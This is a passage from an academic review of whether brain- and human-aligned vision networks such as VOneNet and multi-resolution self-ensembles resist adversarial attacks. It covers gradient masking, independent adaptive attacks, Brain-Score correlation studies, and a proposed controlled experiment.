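VOneNet replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with a fixed simulation of V1, the primary visual cortex. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) gave it 512 filters, each responding to stripes of a particular width and direction. They drew the widths and directions, and the sizes of the filters, from measurements of monkey neurons. Half the filters imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in one exact position, and the rest imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts.

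The last part of the simulation is noise. A real neuron produces a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of that number is about equal to its mean. VOneNet copies this during both training and use. Its units respond to a picture with an average of 0.324 simulated spikes, so the noise in a single unit has a standard deviation of about 0.57 and is typically larger than the signal.

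Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The attack column averages six versions of PGD, using three norms at two strengths each:

| Network | Unaltered | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

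VOneNet nearly matched the adversarially trained network under attack and did much better on unaltered pictures, without needing attacks to be generated during training. However, the perturbations were small, at about 0.25/255 and 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, while the other network had trained against 4/255. At 4/255, VOneNet's own inventors reduced its accuracy almost to chance, so it offers practically no protection at the size that robustness tests commonly use. It is still unclear whether its gains against smaller perturbations would survive a better attack.

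Dapello and colleagues tested this more carefully than most defenders do. They wrote the noise in a form that lets gradients pass through it, and averaged ten gradients at every step of PGD, as Athalye and colleagues recommend. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, this lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. A larger search, with up to 128 gradients per step and better step sizes, lowered it to 26%, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary network. Larger budgets always lowered accuracy, eventually to zero, and more steps always helped the attack. The inventors therefore ran an adaptive evaluation of their own defence, and found none of the usual signs of gradient masking that they checked for. But all of their attacks used gradients, so they would not have noticed if a query-only attack did better.

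Hoak and colleagues compared alignment and robustness across the models in Brain-Score, a public library that scores networks on their resemblance to biological vision. Of 197 available models, they dropped 72 for practical reasons such as broken download links. They also dropped all seven VOne models in the set because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute the failure to "gradient alteration or masking" and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust VOneNets are.

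The doubt is reasonable because noise has hidden the weaknesses of many defences. In 2022 Nicolas Papernot and co-authors found that most defences that randomly transform the picture are weaker than people thought, and fail even under standard PGD. VOneNet adds noise inside the network rather than to the picture, but the attacker faces a similar problem.

Still, an attack that doesn't run gives no measurement. Attacks on models with masked gradients usually finish but overstate robustness, so a crash could equally come from the software. Hoak and colleagues describe using AutoAttack's standard set of four attacks, which assumes that a model always gives the same answer for the same picture, but VOneNet's answers vary. AutoAttack also has a version for randomised models, which they do not report trying. Because they excluded VOneNet, the robust accuracy that Dapello and colleagues reported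 for it remains an upper bound that nobody has confirmed with a stronger attack.

A cleaner test is possible with the noise switched off. Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then removed the noise during the attack and the final classification. More than half of the gain in robustness remained. With the noise gone, it could not hide the network's gradients, so this part of the gain probably comes from features that the later layers learned from being trained with noise. A different kind of attack, which starts from images that already fool the network and searches for smaller changes that still do, gave almost the same results on the noise-free network as PGD. The standard AutoAttack should also run on this network.

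The same experiments make it less clear that VOneNet is robust because it resembles the brain. When Dapello and colleagues trained it without any noise, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 percentage points, to about 20%, only slightly above the ordinary network's. Yet the versions with and without noise predicted the responses of real V1 neurons about equally well. Drawing the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, did not measurably change robustness under attack. However, adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total gain on attacks and corruptions, so the V1-like filters do contribute when combined with noise.

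Later work has not settled this question. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) uses VOneNets with the noise removed and focuses on image corruptions.

### Many resolutions and many layers

Independent researchers have attacked the second defence, but not VOneNet. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts from the observation that people never classify a single still image. The eyes constantly make small movements, and vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so the brain receives a stream of shifted and blurred versions of the same object.

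Their network learns to classify a stack of several versions of the same picture. From a CIFAR picture 32 pixels wide, the software makes copies with the detail of pictures 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. It adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour.

The second idea uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on each layer's output and found that when an attack made the last layer output "car" for a picture of a dog, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted "dog". They combined these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one badly wrong layer on the result.

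Suppose three layers give a dog picture these scores for "dog" and "car": 5 and 1, 4 and 2, 0 and 20. The attack has fooled only the third layer, but a plain average gives 3 for "dog" and about 7.7 for "car". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves 0 and −4, 0 and −2, −20 and 0. Next it subtracts the highest remaining score in each category, which here is 0 both times. Finally it takes a middle value for each category instead of the average. "Dog" gets 0, "car" gets −2, and the answer is "dog". (For layers of one network, the actual rule takes the third-highest score, because early layers are less accurate.)

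Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these robust accuracies at 8/255 under AutoAttack's version for randomised models:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model, adversarially trained | 73.7% | 42.7% |
| Their model, no adversarial training | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Their model, light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |

If these figures had held up, a model inspired by biology would have matched or beaten the best adversarially trained models at a demanding attack budget. There were reasons to doubt the figures even before anyone attacked the model again. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so the sampling error is about four percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the same results also list an accuracy of 37.3% after the last attack in the set, which is below the earlier record. The headline figure of 48.2% is probably higher because it was measured after showing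 the attacked images to the network again with fresh noise.

CrossMax also makes gradients less useful to an attacker. In the example, the score for "car" depends on the second layer, so an attacker can learn from the gradient how to change that layer's score, but little about the others. Once the second layer's score has moved far enough, the result depends on a different layer and the gradient changes direction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game and count it as a strength, but it makes successful attacks harder to find without showing that none exist.

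Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, concluded that the randomness and the combining rule together masked the gradients. They trained models with the code Fort and Lakshminarayanan released and attacked them with established adaptive methods. At the same budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. They used only 100 test pictures, which makes the final figures uncertain by three or four points, but that is far too little to explain the drop.

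Those results, from February 2025, correct a first version that had put robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack limited changes across rounds. Each round should have kept the picture within 8/255 of the original, but instead allowed another 8/255 of change to the previous round's picture. The change reached about 30/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after the full twenty, which anyone would notice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. Evaluation bugs can make a defence look weak as easily as strong, and anyone can check for this one by measuring the final change against the original picture.

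Fort, one of the model's inventors, also ran a correctly limited attack on a stronger version that combines all 54 layers of a larger network. This version kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which Fort calls a preliminary figure. An ordinary network would keep almost no accuracy under the same limit, so some of the robustness may be real. But if the figure is in the low twenties, the attack removed about half of the model's claimed accuracy and left it well below the record of 42.7%, set by an adversarially trained model. Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive attack on the stronger version.

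Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks did not really cause errors. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of categories. Most people chose the same categories as the model, road for a picture of a house and mountain for a picture of the sea. Bartoldson and colleagues had such cases in mind when they argued that a perfect score is the wrong target. These cases could explain part of the drop, but two selected pictures can't show how much. To find out, researchers would need to show people a random sample of the successful attacks and let them answer freely.

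### Attacks that look meaningful

The case also tests Fort and Lakshminarayanan's proposal that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. This proposal matters for human-aligned models in general. Attacks on their model did look meaningful, since pushing a picture towards another category produced recognisable traces of that category instead of the usual noise. Yet Zhang and colleagues still found pictures within the budget that fooled the released version about nine times in ten.

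One reason may be that how an attack looks depends on the attacker's method as well as on the model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built attacks out of changes at several resolutions, and these looked meaningful even when they targeted CLIP, which had no special protection. A search that favours large, smooth changes will find them even if a noisier change would also have worked.

The same caution applies to attacks on harmonized networks. Linsley and colleagues found that these attacks mostly change the parts of a picture that people use.

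### What the other methods have faced

The other human-aligned methods have had much less scrutiny. For each one, the table gives the strongest test in the main studies and any attack that someone designed for that method:

| Method | Strongest test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental diet | PGD at about 0.25/255 | None reported |
| AligNet | No norm-limited attack | None reported |
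| Neural guidance | AutoAttack | None reported |
| Neural harmonizer | Carlini–Wagner attack and short PGD searches | None reported |
| VOneNet | PGD averaged over noise | By its inventors; a gain at 1/255, almost none at 4/255 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | AutoAttack for randomised models at 8/255 | By others; most of the accuracy lost on the released version |

Among the methods that have not been tested with an adaptive attack, neural guidance has the best result, because its advantage over unguided networks held under AutoAttack. The developmental diet and the harmonizer have been tested only against gradient-based attacks. DINOv2's collapse in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests shows how much a stronger search for adversarial examples can change such results.

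Neural guidance, AligNet and the developmental diet change only how a network learns. The trained network is an ordinary one, with no noise, blocked gradients or special rule for combining answers, so plain PGD already targets the whole system and an attacker doesn't need to adapt it. Gradient masking can still happen by accident, but a thorough standard attack should measure the robustness of these networks more accurately than that of VOneNet or Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model, which are in the last rows of the table.

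An adaptive attack on these models would therefore consist mostly of a better search. One technique that Tramèr and colleagues used successfully would suit models trained on similarity judgements. The attacker changes a photograph of a llama, for example, until its features inside the network match those of a picture from another category, such as a lizard. This targets the features that the human judgements were supposed to improve, rather than the final scores.

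The harmonizer's results deserve more suspicion, because its training acts on the gradient and could misdirect a short search. An attacker who knew this would search only for changes to the background, leaving alone the parts that people use, such as a monkey's face, and would start from many random points. The attacker would also try a query-only attack such as Square Attack. If either attack fooled the model with smaller changes than the short PGD searches found, the reported tolerance would be too high.

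## Across many models, do human likeness and robustness go together?

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who trained a few networks with their own method and compared them with ordinary ones. Another approach is to collect many existing models and check whether the more human-like ones also withstand attacks better. If human likeness protects models in general, they should, whatever made them human-like. Researchers can also test whether adversarial training makes models more human-like as a side effect. If it does, the two properties might have a common basis.

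### 144 models under AutoAttack

Hoak and colleagues tested this on models from Brain-Score. In the published version of their study, which covers more models than an earlier draft, they started with 240 models. They removed 89 that did not suit ImageNet or that they could not attack properly, along with the seven VOneNets. They scored the remaining 144 on 105 benchmarks and attacked them with AutoAttack at three budgets.

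The benchmarks fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal responses with recordings from visual areas such as V1, V2, V4 and IT. Behavioural benchmarks compare a model's answers and mistakes with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, for example on corrupted photographs, so a high score on them does not necessarily mean the model is human-like.

For each group, Hoak and colleagues averaged a model's scores and calculated how much of the variance in robust accuracy the average explained:

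| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of the links at 1/255 was statistically significant. Even at the smallest budget, the links are of little practical use, because knowing a model's behavioural score would reduce the typical error in guessing its robust accuracy by only about 3%.

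Accuracy on unaltered images, rather than human likeness, may also explain part of the link at 0.25/255. Robust accuracy can't exceed it, so a model that starts out more accurate will usually still be ahead under a very weak attack. The engineering group, which includes ordinary ImageNet accuracy, predicted robustness best at this budget, which fits that explanation. Hoak and colleagues report no analysis that holds ordinary accuracy constant. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths held it constant for shifted images, only a small part of the link with alignment remained.

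The lack of a link at 1/255 is also hard to interpret. In Dapello and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept less than 1% accuracy at that budget. If most of the 144 models also scored close to zero, there was little variation for any benchmark to predict. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets to avoid this problem, so their study has no results at 4/255, where robustness tests usually start.

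### The benchmarks that predict better

Hoak and colleagues also correlated each benchmark separately with robust accuracy, because an average can hide a few useful benchmarks among many useless ones. The correlations varied widely. At the two larger budgets, many behavioural benchmarks had negative correlations, so models that behaved more like people on them tended to be less robust.

Among the neural benchmarks, those based on V4 and IT were the best predictors of robustness at the lower budgets. At 1/255, the best predictor was a test of how well a model predicts V2 neurons' responses to natural-looking textures. Among the engineering benchmarks, tests of whether a model follows shape when shape and texture conflict held up best as predictors at 1/255.

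The behavioural benchmarks that stood out, mainly at the smallest budget, use distorted silhouettes. People find these harder to recognise than networks do, which suggests that networks depend less on an object's overall structure. Models that struggled as people do tended to be more robust. Hoak and colleagues infer that the ability to recognise objects without their overall structure harms robustness, but a correlation can't establish that.

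At 1/255, the best of these benchmarks predict robustness better than the averages do, but the correlations are still moderate. The colour scale on the correlation chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 would mean that a benchmark explained 16% of the variation in how the models rank.

The 105 benchmarks and three budgets give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hoak and colleagues describe no correction for this. Chance probably can't explain the strongest results, because the largest of 105 random correlations among 144 models would typically be a little over 0.2. But that estimate assumes the models are independent, and many of them are variants of the same few designs. Testing the best benchmarks on a new set of models would show whether they predict robustness.

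### Two kinds of model in one correlation

A more serious problem is that the collection includes some adversarially trained models. Adversarial training makes networks much more robust and more reliant on shape, so these models alone could produce a correlation.

Suppose that 20 of the 144 models are adversarially trained, and that they take the top 20 places for both robustness and some shape benchmark. Among the other 124, the benchmark has no relation to robustness at all. If a fraction $p$ of the models is in the top group, the rank correlation across the whole collection is about

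$$3p(1-p)$$

With $p = 20/144$, this is 0.36, close to the top of the chart's scale. The numbers are invented, because Hoak and colleagues don't say how many of their models had adversarial training. Still, the example shows how easily a minority of models can create a link that doesn't hold for the rest. In their study of 48 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper analysed those with and without adversarial training separately, and found no link between shape bias and robustness to attack in those without it.

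The same doubt applies to a plot by Hoak and colleagues, which placed models with similar benchmark scores close together. The robust models formed a tight cluster, while the vulnerable ones were scattered. They conclude that models can be vulnerable in many ways, but that robustness goes with one particular kind of alignment. However, the same cluster would appear if most of the robust models were adversarially trained, because their shared training would explain both their robustness and their similar scores. Repeating the analysis without adversarially trained models would help to show which explanation is right.

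### Why a weak correlation leaves the causal question open

Training a model to be more human-like could still make it more robust, despite these results. The models in the collection also differ in size, design, training data and other ways, and those differences can hide a real effect.

Suppose that five of the 144 models had training that made them more human-like and raised their robust accuracy by 10 percentage points, while other differences between the models gave robust accuracy a standard deviation of 10 points. Even a measure that perfectly identified the five models would then explain only about 3% of the variance in robust accuracy. The correlation would look negligible, although a 10-point gain would be useful in practice.

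Existing models may also differ in alignment scores for reasons other than the changes that alignment training makes. For example, Hoak and colleagues found that benchmarks based on fMRI tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness, yet Shao and colleagues made networks more robust by training them to match responses predicted from fMRI. These results are compatible because the fMRI benchmarks measure whether a model and a brain group pictures in similar ways, and a model might score well on that for reasons unrelated to the features that protected Shao and colleagues' networks.

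So the collection gives little reason to expect a model to resist attacks because its average alignment score is high. Whether alignment training improves robustness is a separate question, which needs experiments that change only the training.

### Brain likeness and unfamiliar kinds of picture

*Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better* (I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues, 2024) reports both a correlation and an experiment on distribution shift. The researchers first recorded from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of two macaques as the animals viewed pictures of ten kinds of object in 13 styles, including realistic synthetic images, cartoons, paintings, sketches and silhouettes.

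I Gusti Bagus and colleagues then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the objects from the neurons' responses to the synthetic images. Without further training, the classifier could still recognise objects from responses to the other 12 styles. The researchers estimate from how accuracy grew with more data that about 800 recording sites and 1,000 training images would be enough to match people. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that much of what people need to recognise an object in an unfamiliar style is already present in IT. A model that matched IT closely enough should then share this ability.

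They gave 155 Brain-Score models the same test. The models that best predicted IT responses also did better on the new styles, with a correlation of 0.46. That is stronger than any of the links with average scores in Hoak and colleagues' study, but the improvement itself is small. The fitted curve is

$$y = 0.51\,e^{0.26x}$$

where $x$ is the model's IT score and $y$ its accuracy on new styles. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.6 takes accuracy from about 52% to 60%, on a test with two possible answers where guessing gives 50%.

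For the experiment, they took CORnet-S, a network with a layer meant to correspond to IT, and trained it further. One version learned to label ImageNet pictures and to make that layer's responses resemble the monkey recordings. Its match with IT and its accuracy on new styles both rose. A version trained further on only the labels improved on neither.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, although the comparison version had no second target to learn. A stricter control would include one, as Shao and colleagues did when they trained networks on brain responses to the wrong pictures. I Gusti Bagus and colleagues also ran no attacks in this study, so it supports only the weakest sense of generalisation, to new kinds of image.

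It is less clear which part of the brain a model should match. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a network whose layers model successive visual areas. Classifiers trained on the V2-like layer did better on distorted and unusual pictures than those trained on the other layers, and behaved more like people. They also beat every comparison network with the same architecture. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found that V2 gave much less protection against attacks than later areas did. The best area to imitate may therefore depend on whether the aim is to handle new images or attacks, but the two studies also used very different methods.

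### Shapes that only movement reveals

Video allows a harder test of whether models can ignore an object's appearance. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which an object and its background both had high-contrast textures that camouflaged the object until it moved. People matched the shapes almost perfectly even when the textures differed.

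The researchers compared 1,280 video-capable models against recordings from five areas of monkey cortex. The models that best predicted the neurons' responses were also the best at matching shapes across textures. This result links brain likeness with robustness to a change in appearance, in a task where surface detail in a single frame does not help.

Three of the five areas were in IT, on the pathway for recognising objects. The other two were on the dorsal pathway, better known for processing motion and space. Both pathways carried information about the shapes, but information from the dorsal areas matched people's behaviour more closely. Models trained only to match IT could therefore miss some of the information people use, at least for moving objects.

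Even the models that match the brain best may still fall far short of it on unfamiliar data. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared several classes of network with monkey IT, using videos stripped of shape and texture. Patterns in the monkeys' IT activity carried over from ordinary videos to the stripped ones, but this was not true of any class of network. Video models matched IT better than other networks did, but only on the ordinary videos.

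### What adversarial training does to human likeness

The reverse question is whether robust models become human-like. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of several networks with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50, with adversarial training at ℓ∞ 4/255. The first row gives the share of all conflicting pictures that the network or person classified by shape, and the others give accuracy:

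| Pictures | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and texture in conflict | 17.4% | 43.1% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 58.8% | 75.3% |
| Sketches | 61.3% | 60.5% | 91.6% |
| Rotated | 73.9% | 64.1% | 84.5% |
| Random noise | 38.0% | 26.3% | 55.4% |
| Changed contrast | 83.6% | 29.3% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training made the network more like people on shape and silhouettes, but less like them on rotation and noise. The largest change was on contrast, where the ordinary network was more accurate than people and the adversarially trained one was less than half as accurate as people.

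A likely reason is that a very low-contrast picture consists entirely of small differences in colour value. At 5% of normal contrast, the full range of 255 steps shrinks to about 13. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can move any value up or down by 4, a span of 8 of those 13 steps. A network that has learned to ignore changes of that size may also ignore much of the object. This resembles the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe, in which a model becomes insensitive to changes that matter.

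Gavrikov and colleagues also measured whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong. The usual measure is error consistency, which *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* defines as Cohen's kappa, calculated from whether each of them was right or wrong on each picture:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a network and a person are each right on 80% of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of them. If the actual figure is 76%, error consistency is 0.25. A value of 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

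Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 0.179 to 0.247. Training on ℓ2 attacks raised it by a similar amount, and the other networks also improved. So the robust networks' mistakes were somewhat more like people's, even though the networks' average accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 54.5% to 53.1%.

The transformer XCiT-S12 lost more, falling from 68.9% to 60.6%, while its error consistency rose from 0.195 to 0.241. Whether adversarial training makes networks more human-like therefore depends on whether the test measures reliance on shape, agreement on errors or accuracy on distorted pictures.

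Other studies also find that robust networks have more in common with people. Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs and found that the changes affected what people saw only when they came from a robust network. Reznik and colleagues cite *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that pictures made with adversarially trained networks have effects that carry over to people. A model metamer is a synthetic picture that produces nearly the same responses in a model as a real photograph, whether or not it looks like that photograph to a person.

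Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise a model's metamers, other models usually could not either. Each model seems to miss some differences that people and other models detect. Testing a model only on pictures made with other models might therefore not reveal the differences it misses.

### Pictures that make robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for "controversial stimuli", pictures that would expose the quirks of particular robust classifiers. If two classifiers confidently give different answers for the same picture, at most one can agree with a person, and the person's answer shows which one does, if either.

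An earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) tried this with small, simple images by adjusting the pixels directly. When an ordinary model disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one, which is further evidence that adversarial training brings models closer to people. But when two robust models disagreed, the picture was often unrecognisable, so people's answers were little help in finding where one category ends and another begins.

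To get recognisable objects, Reznik and colleagues searched among the pictures that BigGAN can produce. BigGAN is a network that generates images in the ImageNet categories. Its input here was a list of 128 random numbers and a mixture of two categories, such as lion and race car. For each pair of classifiers, the search looked for an input whose picture minimised

$$-\log p_A - \log q_B$$

where $p_A$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to its assigned category, $A$, and $q_B$ is the probability that the second gives to a different category, $B$. If both classifiers give their assigned category a probability of 90%, the total is about 0.21. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, it is about 4.6, so the search can succeed only by persuading both.

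In each of up to 500 rounds, the evolutionary search generated 22 candidates, scored them, and shifted towards the better ones. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not distort its results.

Reznik and colleagues used eight categories and four classifiers adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 4/255, which makes six pairs of classifiers. For every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of categories, they kept the three pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most, which gave 1,008 pictures. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures with no time limit, choosing between the two categories and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

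On the pictures that targeted them, the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The classifiers matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even when all ten people agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people said they were certain.

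Accounting for the strength of each classifier's preference helped slightly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correspondence, the two convolutional networks scored 0.10 and 0.15. The two transformers' scores were not reliably above zero.

### Did the design force the result?

The four classifiers' scores had to average 50%, but an individual classifier could have scored well above that, as Reznik and colleagues showed with a simulation. They replaced the human answers with simulated ones that followed one classifier's preferences, adding enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. That classifier agreed with the simulated answers on 85.5% to 87.9% of its own targeted pictures, depending on which of the four they used. The other three would have averaged about 38%.

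The simulation shows that each classifier has confident disagreements with people that a search can find, but not how common they are. The search kept only pictures that split a pair, so at least one of the two classifiers disagreed with people on every picture. Two classifiers that agreed with people on nearly everything, but had different rare flaws, could also end up near 50% if the search was good at finding those flaws. A score near 50% therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers are no better than guessing at predicting what people see in general.

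Pictures that targeted other classifiers give a less extreme measure. On these, the four models agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 additional robust models, which were not used in the search, agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Their average was 67.3%, 14 points below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

Agreement among the 17 models was 67.2%, no higher than their agreement with people. Adversarial training evidently had not led them all to divide up the categories in the same non-human way. Much of the disagreement seems to be particular to each model, as with Feather and colleagues' metamers.

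The comparison with people is still a little unfair to the models. The pictures exploited weaknesses of four robust classifiers, and other classifiers with similar designs and training may share some of those weaknesses. Nobody searched for pictures that would make two people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have hidden weaknesses too, which would be very hard to find. The gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller than 14 points.

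### Robust near photographs, unconstrained elsewhere

Reznik and colleagues think this happens because adversarial training constrains a model's answers only close to its training pictures. A generated picture that is half lion and half race car lies far outside the 4/255 limit, so the training doesn't specify where the boundary between the two categories should be. Robust models categorise such pictures differently from people, who do so quite consistently.

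This fits the earlier results on unseen attacks, where protection weakened once the attacker went beyond the limits used in training. The search for controversial pictures could itself serve as such an attack, and it needs only a picture generator and the models' output probabilities. When ten people all see a lion and a classifier confidently labels the picture "race car", the classifier is clearly wrong, even though no norm-limited test would have revealed the mistake.

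Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no reliable link between how much a model agreed with people and its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, its accuracy on unaltered pictures or its size. The rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 models, the study could have missed a moderate link. All the models were also fairly robust, with accuracies of 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack, so the comparison can't show whether robust models agree with people more than ordinary ones do. Gavrikov and colleagues' error scores and Golan and colleagues' results on simpler images suggest that they do.

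Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might do better. These learn what pictures of each category look like, instead of only learning to tell the categories apart, so their training provides some guidance about unusual pictures. They cite earlier work in which such classifiers had a human-like shape bias, made errors similar to people's and came close to human accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Nobody has yet tested whether the category boundaries of generative classifiers match people's on ImageNet pictures. Nor has anyone tested this for networks trained on human similarity judgements, which learn directly from people how categories relate to one another, because all 21 classifiers in the study got their robustness from adversarial training.

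## What experiment would test whether the robustness generalises?

Existing models differ in too many ways to show how human alignment affects robustness, so researchers would have to train networks that differ only in human alignment. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, had the same problem when they attacked six released models that match images to text. An independent classifier was much more likely to recognise the attacker's target in the pictures when the attacked model had been adversarially trained. Yang and Zhou don't attribute this to adversarial training, because the training recipes also differed in other ways, and they call for experiments that vary only the strength of that training.

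Neural guidance would be a good method to test first. It has the best results of the human-aligned methods under a standard attack, and a single number, the weight $\alpha$ on the brain target, controls its strength. The same experiment would also work for similarity judgements or the developmental diet, with different control groups.

### Forty networks

Every network would be a ResNet-50 trained on the same 100 ImageNet categories, with the same number of training steps. The training team would vary only what the network learns besides the labels:

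| Group | Added to ordinary training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | Baseline |
| Brain, at three strengths | Predicted responses of a late brain region | Does robustness rise with alignment? |
| Shuffled sham | The same responses, paired with the wrong pictures | Would any extra task help? |
| Non-human sham | Late-layer features of another network | Would any informative target help? |
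| Adversarially trained | PGD attacks at 4/255 | Comparison with the standard defence |
| Combined | Brain responses and PGD attacks | Does alignment add to that defence? |

That makes eight groups, counting each strength separately. Each group would have five networks trained from different random starting weights (seeds), for 40 in total.

The experiment needs a sham target as a control because even a shuffled target can improve a network. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), a shuffled target made networks somewhat more robust to random noise, though less so than the real one. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), shuffled recordings from monkey V1 improved ordinary accuracy as much as real recordings did, but the real ones gave more protection against attacks.

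The method of shuffling also matters. For one of its controls, *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019) shuffled each neuron's responses separately, which keeps each neuron's range of activity but destroys the patterns across neurons. Moving each picture's whole list of responses to another picture would keep those patterns, so the sham would differ from the real target only in which responses go with which picture.

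Even a well-made shuffled target is a weak control, because a network can only memorise its arbitrary pairings. A non-human target is a harder test. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced brain recordings with similarities calculated from a set of images and got comparable robustness to noise and to transferred FGSM attacks. For a fair comparison, networks should match the non-human target about as closely as the brain target.

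*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* reports that robustness to noise rose steadily with the weight on the neural target. The new experiment would test whether robustness to attacks also rises with this weight, and whether it tracks how well the model matches brain responses to new pictures. The training team would choose the three weights based on that match and ordinary accuracy. They would not use attack results, because the attacks would then no longer be unseen.

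### Attacks that the training team has not seen

A separate test team would choose the attacks, budgets and analyses before training begins. It could publish a hash of the plan (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) and reveal the plan once the networks are finished. Yang and Zhou fixed their design in this way before their main tests.

The experiment would test the models against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and eight families of attack with no pixel limit, such as warping, recolouring, weather and overlaid shapes. The test team should hold out whole families from training, because small variations on a familiar attack are too easy to resist. The networks that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on masked pictures were robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours. At least two families should be new, since the training team can read about any published attack.

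The experiment would need to measure accuracy at several attack budgets. In their 2019 guidance, Carlini and colleagues advise raising the budget until every attack succeeds. An ℓ∞ budget of half the colour range can turn any picture solid grey, so accuracy should fall to chance by that point. Using several budgets also guards against a floor effect. If all 40 networks score near zero at 4/255, their scores can't be used to compare them, but scores at 1/255 might differ. The test team would use a spare ordinary network to choose the main budgets in advance.

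Unequal attacks could also produce a false difference between groups. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets bias robustness tests. The experiment should therefore attack every network with the same code, using several random starting points and enough steps that doubling them does not change the result. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes also running the attack on a version of the defended network with adversarial examples planted in it. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the real network is little evidence that the network is robust.

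A picture should count as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack $a$ in the set $A$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a \in A}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone reduces accuracy to 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces it to 0%.

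The experiment would also measure accuracy on familiar pictures and on naturally shifted ones, such as sketches and new breeds of dog, with and without attacks. Human alignment might help with sketches and with attacked photographs but not with attacked sketches, and only attacking the sketches would reveal that. This matters because a real attacker can choose an unusual picture.

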